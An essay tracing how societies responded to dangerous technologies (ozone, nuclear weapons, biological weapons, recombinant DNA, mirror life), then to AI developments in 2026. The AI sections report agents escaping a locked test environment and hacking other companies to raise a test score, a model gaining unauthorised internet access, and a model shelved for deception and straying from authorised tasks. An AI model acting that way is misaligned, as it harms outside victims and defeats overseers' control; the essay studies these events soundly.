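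British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole. The signatories wrote the treaty so that they could tighten its limits without negotiating a new one. In 1990 they decided to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to convert their factories. In 2016 the parties agreed to cut back one family of CFC substitutes because those gases warm the climate.

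Self-interest explains a good deal of this. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted controls for years and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. It backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The US government had even less reason to hesitate, because its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country joined. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, as Barrett and Dannenberg recommend.

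But the prospect of a ban helped to create the substitute that made the ban affordable. DuPont had little reason to develop a more expensive gas while customers could still buy the cheap one. Self-interest made the agreement easy to keep, but people first had to work out what their interests were. The government's estimate depended on thirteen years of work by scientists, most of whom had no commercial stake in the result.

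### Nuclear weapons and two Soviet officers

A group of scientists on the American atomic bomb project warned in June 1945, before anyone had used the weapon, that an arms race would follow unless countries agreed to control the bomb. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, refused. The two countries did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963.

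Concern about fallout did more than concern about the arms race to bring that treaty about. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and radioactive ash fell on the people of nearby islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961. In the summer of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October, the three countries agreed to test only underground. The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race, because they went on to explode more bombs underground than they ever had in the open.

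The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and committed the other members to doing without. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The five had an obvious interest in keeping others out, and many of the others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. Anders Sandberg, who elsewhere defends the idea of civilizational virtue, compares attempts to restrain technology in *Differential Technology Development*. He notes that governments couldn't keep the basic science of the bomb secret but could restrict materials and components, and that political pressure did more than law to make the system work. This took patience, since governments have had to keep up the pressure for more than half a century.

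The clearest examples of practical wisdom come from individuals. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By one account, its captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a false alarm, though he wasn't sure it was one.

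The Soviet state deserves little credit for either man's judgment. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook properly during the alarm. An organisation that wanted more officers like him would have treated him as the US Navy treats a sailor who halts flights for good reason.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using bacterial weapons but not making or storing them. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all developed biological weapons. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

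Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was both wise and convenient. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that the United States gained little from them because it already had nuclear weapons, and that perfecting a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly help countries that could not afford a nuclear bomb. Many officers also thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be useful in battle. So Nixon gave up weapons his country hardly wanted, though governments often keep weapons like that anyway.

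The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded its own weapons programme. It worked through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the convention did not provide for inspections. They learned much more when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

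If an effective response must stop the largest offender, the lag for biological weapons was at least 67 years. Compliance was harder to check than in Törbel, where villagers could count one another's cows, because nobody outside the Soviet Union could count its fermenters. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Sandberg thinks a strong taboo still limits the spread of these weapons, "at least for now".

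### Asilomar

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 other researchers could join DNA from different species quite easily, and a group of them publicly asked for someone to look into the dangers. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues called on scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

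About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. According to ORF Middle East, their guidelines influenced the 1976 rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. Few people who call for caution also plan how to end it, and Asilomar is the best example of flexibility among the five cases.

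The scientists had selfish reasons too. Lawyers at the meeting warned that they might be liable for accidents, and many feared that politicians would write stricter rules if they did not write their own. The delay set their work back by months but did not end their careers, and no company yet depended on the technique. Most of the scientists relied on public money, so the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants.

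The organisers of Asilomar also kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons just as the Soviet Union was starting to apply the same genetic techniques to them. The public had little say, although the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel let the work resume with a few extra safeguards. Asilomar shows that scientists will wait when they are unsure, but it probably doesn't show that waiting saved anyone, because the hazard turned out to be much smaller than people had feared.

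### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on earth uses left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have everything reversed. Ireland explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that human antibodies might not work against it, and the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it. Nobody has made one, and experts think it would take another ten to thirty years.

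In 1992, scientists first warned against trying to create mirror cells. Public funders in the United States, China and Europe nevertheless paid for early work on them. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $3 million to researchers who hoped to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Counting from the 1992 warning, more than thirty years passed before anyone organised a serious response.

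In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had held that grant, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal Science. One of them, the biochemist Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells and told Scientific American that she could now list the steps needed to build one (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). The group recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists do not believe anyone is still trying to create them.

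Of the five cases, this one best fits the definition of a virtue. The scientists gave up their own projects because the work might harm other people, and no accident or law had forced them to. Von Neumann expected people to accept such restraint only after the disasters they feared had happened.

Governments have been slower. The United States Government's policy of 20 July 2026 on high-risk life sciences research forbids federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, but mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and according to the policy, only a new law could stop every American organisation. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), no government had passed a law against mirror life by September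 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether it was time to ban the research.

Restraint has also required little sacrifice so far. Drug developers are interested in mirror-image molecules, which seem to last longer in the body, but they do not need a living mirror cell to make them. UNU, the United Nations' university, describes the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", so a rule could in principle allow one and forbid the other. However, the UN's scientific advisers warned in a brief that Ireland quotes that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and widen the range of people able to attempt it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that managing the harm afterwards would not work, because knowledge of how to make the organism could spread quickly. It calls for every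 actor capable of creating mirror life to choose not to, now and in the future, with no end date.

### Technologies left on the drawing board

Five famous cases are a small sample, and people may remember them because the dangers were dramatic. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, searched for technologies that people could have developed but delayed or abandoned. He describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and elsewhere mentions a longlist of about 160 candidates.

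Some delays were accidental. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases look more deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up plans to scatter radioactive dust as a weapon. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. By Maas's count, 31 to 38 countries started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most of them stopped.

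Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon nobody built leaves little trace. When historians notice one, they tend to assume it would never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would predict from rational self-interest, and better than many people expected at the time.

The first half of that argument is convincing, but some of the examples on the list are questionable. Maas includes an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication, but the US Air Force launched them in 1963 and then lost interest as communications satellites improved. He says treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War, but the United States had stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam about five years before countries signed the treaty against it. He also attributes the decline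 of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine, but the electric cars' batteries must also have contributed.

Maas says that many of his cases need more work and that motives are hard to establish. Often the people in charge thought a project would fail or cost too much, or they lost a fight with another department. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". The other cases are not evidence of virtue, but they may still be useful to a government that wants to slow a technology down, since it could also use budgets and rival departments to do so.

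Sandberg, who compared past bans on technologies, thinks bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are large and when many parties are involved. Nuclear weapons need visible facilities, and hardly anyone wants mirror life, but biological weapons can be developed in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and some governments wanted them. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective.

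Maas did not think these precedents made restraint over AI likely. The technologies that people abandoned often took a long time to develop with no profitable product along the way, were controlled by a single institution, or were disliked by the public. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were weaker or absent for AI. The American polls of 2026 suggest that public dislike of AI, at least, is now common.

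### Only survivors can compile the record

If a nuclear war had killed everybody in 1962, nobody would now be writing about the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis. Any species that looks back on its history will find that it has survived so far, whether it was careful or reckless. So a record of survival may make the odds look better than they were. Philosophers call this effect an anthropic shadow, because it hides the disasters that would have left no observers.

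Suppose humanity is either careful, with a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself in each decade, or reckless, with a 30 per cent chance. The chance of surviving the eight decades after 1945 would be about 92 per cent (0.99⁸) for a careful humanity and about 6 per cent (0.7⁸) for a reckless one. If survival were ordinary evidence, it would favour the careful humanity by about sixteen to one. According to the objection, survival favours neither, because nobody would have been left to observe extinction.

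The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who is still alive after all fifty expert marksmen in a firing squad have fired. Although he could never have observed his own death, his survival still needs explaining, and he should suspect that they meant to miss. On this view survival does count as evidence, although philosophers still disagree about how much.

The objection is also strongest for dangers that would leave no one alive, such as the worst forms of mirror life. Even a large nuclear war would probably have left some survivors to record it, so the absence of one since 1945 is real, if limited, evidence. A thinner ozone layer would have caused many cancers, but neither it nor most accidents with recombinant DNA would have killed everyone, so the objection hardly affects what people can learn from Montreal or Asilomar. But those cases are less like the disasters that people most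 want to predict.

Near misses make the historical record less misleading, because the people involved survive to report them. The risk of nuclear war depends on how often crises occur and how likely each one is to end in war, and historians can at least try to count the crises. If there have been ten serious crises, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through them all was about 90 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it was about 35 per cent, and at 20 per cent it was about 11 per cent. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even.

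The correction is only partial, because nobody can measure how close a near miss came. An alarm that several people check and dismiss within minutes may show that the safeguards work, but Arkhipov was on that submarine by chance. Governments also hide such episodes, and his role was not widely known until 2002. The count also has its own survivorship problem. Worlds with many close calls are less likely to last, so the survivors will on average remember fewer close calls than a reckless species would normally have.

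Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because abandoned weapons are easy to forget. The anthropic shadow makes them too optimistic about survival, because no one would be left to observe the worst catastrophes. These errors run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Learning or luck

Some of the luck lay in chemistry and physics, and patience would not have helped much without it. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If manufacturers had used bromine compounds instead, the world might have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s, probably before chemists understood the cause. Similarly, Bostrom stressed that nuclear bombs turned out to need rare materials.

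But people also learned in the ordinary sense, by noticing a particular fault and correcting it. Within a year of the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed the test ban and set up a direct line so that the next crisis would go better. Diplomats had seen what happened to a biological weapons treaty without inspectors, so they gave the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 an inspectorate, and Sandberg judges the convention's enforcement fairly effective. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used the machinery they had built for one group of gases to limit another.

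The learning did not always spread. More than fifty years after countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it still has no inspectors. Nor do the response lags get steadily shorter, as one might expect if humanity were growing wiser. The quickest response before mirror life came in the 1970s, while the Soviet Union was expanding its germ weapons. Both quick responses came where a small group of scientists controlled the work and had little to lose by stopping, while the lag was more than a decade where armies or large industries had a stake. If humanity had an inborn ability to handle dangerous technologies, its response should not depend so heavily on who stands to lose money or power.

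Restraint also has to be maintained. Bostrom has conjectured that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg takes this as a reason to work on the order in which technologies arrive, so that protections such as vaccines or detectors come before the dangers they guard against. A twenty-year delay is then worth a great deal if people use it to build defences, but much less if they only wait, because restraint would then have to last for ever, through every change of government and every new generation of scientists. If it had a 5 per cent chance of breaking down in each decade, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century.

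## Whether collective learning can keep pace with AI

Most responses to earlier technologies took more than a decade. People had that much time because dangerous technologies arrived one at a time, usually years apart. Several writers since von Neumann have argued that a species could learn from every danger it meets and still fall behind if new dangers arrive faster than it learns.

### Machines that outrun their makers

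The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a machine can escape people's control just by being faster than they are. A checkers program of his day could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. The programmer might eventually work out its strategy, but only after losing. Wiener wrote that people are so slow that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", much as a driver may see a wall too late to brake.

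An off switch is only a partial answer, because people may not realize in time that they need to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory can stop the machines at any time, but he might still go bankrupt if he only learns from his unsold stock that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

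Wiener also saw a limit to learning from experience. He imagined a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear attack. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would have changed too much in the meantime for the lessons to apply. He added that a good chess theorist has to judge how much of the past is still relevant. Anyone who cites the Montreal Protocol as a model for governing AI is making a similar judgment, and no one can tell from the historical record whether it is right.

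Gary Marchant, a law professor, described the corresponding problem for legal systems in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he co-edited. He calls it the pacing problem and gives two causes. Lawmakers tend to write rules as though technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt. The gap could therefore widen even if technology advanced at a constant speed. Marchant has recommended more use of "soft law", such as codes of conduct and voluntary standards, because people can write and revise it quickly, but its weakness is that nobody has to obey it.

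In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei makes Marchant's complaint about AI, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Yet governments can move quickly when a single official has the power to act. That same month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns without defining them. The department acted fast enough, but one can't tell whether it acted wisely without knowing its reasons.

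### A century of inventions in ten years

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen agrees with von Neumann that people have so far coped "surprisingly well" with the problems technology creates. If superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the rest to future generations. But he fears that it will speed up the whole process, and in particular that it could hasten the discovery of what he calls recipes for ruin, which are cheap, simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. They resemble Bostrom's black balls, but Nielsen stresses that a recipe may be ruinous in one world and harmless in another. For example, a new germ is much less dangerous to people who are immune to it.

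Nielsen also explains why people may be slow to recognise such dangers. If someone can describe a path to catastrophe in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, so the description is little evidence of what a superhuman intelligence might find. A convincing enough warning might lead people to prevent the disaster and then doubt that it was ever likely. And responsible people hesitate to publish instructions for destroying the world. The response lag begins only when people recognise a danger, which may by then have existed for years.

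In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI could soon do enough research to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. To make the argument about speed more concrete, they imagine the events of the past hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours instead of 13 days, but President Kennedy would need just as long to read a memo, consult his advisers and sleep. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting to prepare now, because people will have to make some decisions before AI is good enough to help with them.

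One objection is that research depends on more than intelligence. A brilliant chemist still has to wait for her experiments, and a drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond. Nielsen accepts that some of these bottlenecks will remain, but he expects AI to remove many. The objection is much weaker for software, where a computer can run an experiment in seconds. The most alarming discoveries of 2026 were in software and mathematics.

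### How many dangers are open at once

Some invented numbers make the argument more exact. Suppose a new danger arrives every five years, and people need fifteen years to deal with each one. On average three dangers will be open at any time. In general, the number of open dangers *L* is the rate of arrival λ times the response lag *W*:

*L* = λ*W*

The same formula describes queues in shops, and the management scientist John Little proved in 1961 that it holds under very general conditions.

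| Arrival of new dangers | Response lag | Dangers open at once |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 15 years | 3 |
| Two a year | 15 years | 30 |
| Two a year | 18 months | 3 |
| One a year | 7.5 years | 7.5 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario corresponds to the second row. If each open danger had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, three such dangers would have about a 6 per cent chance of causing at least one within twenty years. With thirty dangers, the chance would be about 45 per cent, even if people were just as careful and learned just as quickly.

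They could respond ten times as fast, slow the arrival of new dangers, or do some of each. Halving both the rate of new dangers and the lag in responding cuts the number of open dangers by three quarters (last row), so neither remedy has to be enough on its own.

The sum is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the lag stays the same however many dangers there are. Suppose a legislature can deal with one danger every four years. It keeps up if one arrives every five years, but if two arrive each year, the backlog grows by 1.75 dangers a year and each new one waits longer than the last. The sum also treats all dangers as equal, though a hundred small ones might matter less than one nuclear arms race.

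### What Anthropic thinks a wiser civilization would do

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a statement of the values it wants its AI models to have. Anthropic wrote that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. It called its own existence a bet that taking part in AI development is better than leaving it to others, and it accepted full responsibility for its actions regardless.

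The statement is a remarkable criticism for a company to publish about its own industry. But Anthropic, unlike civilization, can act on that criticism, and it also contributes to the commercial pressure it regrets. The statement fits Collins's view that humanity's failings create obligations for the agents within it. Whether Anthropic and the others met those obligations depends on what they did over the rest of the year.

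| Action in 2026 | Who acted | Cost to them | Position on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Employees of rival AI companies | Small | More than 1,300 signatories by September |
| Pauses in training | Mainly OpenAI | Days or weeks of work | Over, but with lasting new rules |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A planned October release | A later model is on sale |
| Outside assessors | Anthropic and OpenAI | Less secrecy, possible bad publicity | In place |
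| White House accord | Six companies and the president | Hardly any so far | Voluntary |
| Incident channel and talks | United States and China | Hardly any | Agreed |
| Limit on AI building AI | Anthropic | 14 days at a time | In force at one company |
| Disclosure about cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | Results withheld, early security upgrades | Just announced |

### The letter of 28 July

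Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several of the year's events that gave AI workers reason to be nervous. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that people had overlooked for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test.

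A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to a copy of the list on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). About a quarter withheld their names, so some probably expected trouble at work.

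The risk was modest for most of the others. Senior executives signed too, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped write the text. The signatories went to the government on the grounds that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the rest do.

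The letter's "we" is a group of individuals acting jointly across rival companies. Like some of the players in Hauser's game, they seem willing to hold back if everyone else has to, and they tried to persuade others, as Schwenkenbecher recommends. They deserve some credit for foresight. But nobody had to give up anything, and an actual slowdown would be enormously expensive, since Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on optimism about AI.

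### Pauses after a fright

Altman said that the July break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated its own incidents, but that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models.

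The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which would have slowed OpenAI by only about 7 per cent over a year even if all work had stopped. They therefore did little to delay new dangers and were more useful as time for repairs. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its strongest models constantly test the containment for weaknesses. Wiener would have especially approved of this testing, because an order to halt can come only after somebody notices that something is wrong.

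OpenAI showed some flexibility by changing its rules when the evidence changed, but it is harder to call the company cautious. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers also risks lawsuits and lost customers, and fear of those would explain the pauses about as well as conscience does.

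The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved the plan in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI gave up a major release while competitors were selling theirs, and no law required it to.

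This is the closest real parallel to the imaginary company that held its system back from March until September. The reason for the delay was good but also commercial, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them. A dangerous model that customers loved would be a better test of OpenAI's patience. The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI has yet to show what it would do if a model failed its tests for a year.

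### The leader who asks everyone to slow down

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", his September call for a slowdown, Amodei wanted companies to admit outside evaluators and wanted democratic governments to work with the industry on governing the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to seek safety agreements with China while still restricting technology exports there.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that sceptics had similarly read the company's warning in June as a strategy to attract regulation while Anthropic raced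 on.

But commercial interest doesn't explain everything. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, even though it might have frozen their companies in second or third place. They may have wanted time to catch up, or they may have been frightened. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning a purely commercial company would prefer to avoid. However, the law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, so this too could be fear of liability.

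According to *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* (Saunders, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" and told the companies to stop pretending that they needed permission. This is a fair challenge to anyone who blames the race on "humanity", but it doesn't answer the employees' point that a company that slows down alone will mostly just lose customers to a less careful one.

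Amodei partly accepted the challenge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for others, and said it had often given up revenue or part of its lead. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who joined because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

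He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The economics of group patience suggests that this plan to be patient later would be more convincing if Anthropic bound itself to it now, while the stakes are smaller.

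### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and government power over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

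Of all the year's proposals, this one deals most directly with the arrival of new dangers. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 270 days and cut the rate of new models by a third. If AI later shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would stretch it to 120 days and cut the rate by three quarters. The rule would therefore do little at today's speeds and more as development accelerated, when people would need it. Anthropic's 14 days would cut the rate by about 7 per cent in the first case and 32 per cent in the second.

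These figures are upper limits, because engineers and older models could keep working during the wait. The benefit also depends on how people use the time. Ninety days is long enough to test a model thoroughly but much too short for a legislature to pass a law.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can afford auditors and idle months more easily than a small one. But in September Sacks had told the same companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. If they shouldn't help write the rules and can't safely act alone, somebody else has to write them, and the administration had not offered to. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the reception elsewhere was also unfavorable.

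### Outsiders inside the laboratories

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, nearly the same access as its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic may require narrow redactions in a METR report but can't veto its publication. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four assessors will publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

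The assessors could shorten the response lag, because they may notice a fault before it becomes a scandal. They can also see the kind of information that the pilots of the 737 MAX lacked. Both companies took a risk in giving them access, because an assessor who reads internal messages might find something much more embarrassing than a bad test score.

OpenAI followed Anthropic within about a month, as one would expect if there were a Race to the Top. But OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after its own break-ins, and both companies had signed an accord in late September that recommended outside evaluators. All three may have contributed. The arrangements are only weeks old and no law requires them, so a new chief executive or a bad quarter could end them.

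### Governments and the year's soft law

The accord was the US government's main response to the summer's incidents. On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia met President Trump and signed the one-page document, which he called "morally binding". According to Basu, it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions future laws only vaguely. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

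The accord is soft law of the kind Marchant recommends. The six companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI's admission about the escaped agents, compared with 18 months in the table of invented numbers. They committed themselves openly, as Fricker requires, but have yet to show that they will reliably keep their promises. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". If Sacks's view prevails, this quick voluntary response may have delayed a slower but enforceable one.

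Other American politicians disagree about who should act. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and said companies were responsible for making AI safe. Ten days earlier, the lead sponsors of three state laws on the most advanced AI had called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Their legislatures were among the few that had acted before the alarm, though a state can't do much about a model trained elsewhere.

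The United States and China took small steps together. After meeting President Xi Jinping in May, Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up that hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, whereas the United States and China agreed to this channel before any known AI crisis between them.

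A channel doesn't oblige either government to stop anything, and further progress has been uneven. Within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

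Self-interest explains most of this, since neither government wants an accident that the other mistakes for an attack. It may also limit what they do next. The two governments left Shenzhen still arguing about AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and keep the restrictions. A Chinese official could easily suspect that "pacing" means keeping China behind, and nobody has yet proposed a way for each side to check that the other has slowed down.

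### A danger with its remedy ready

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on 5 December. They have not named the algorithms or revealed their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

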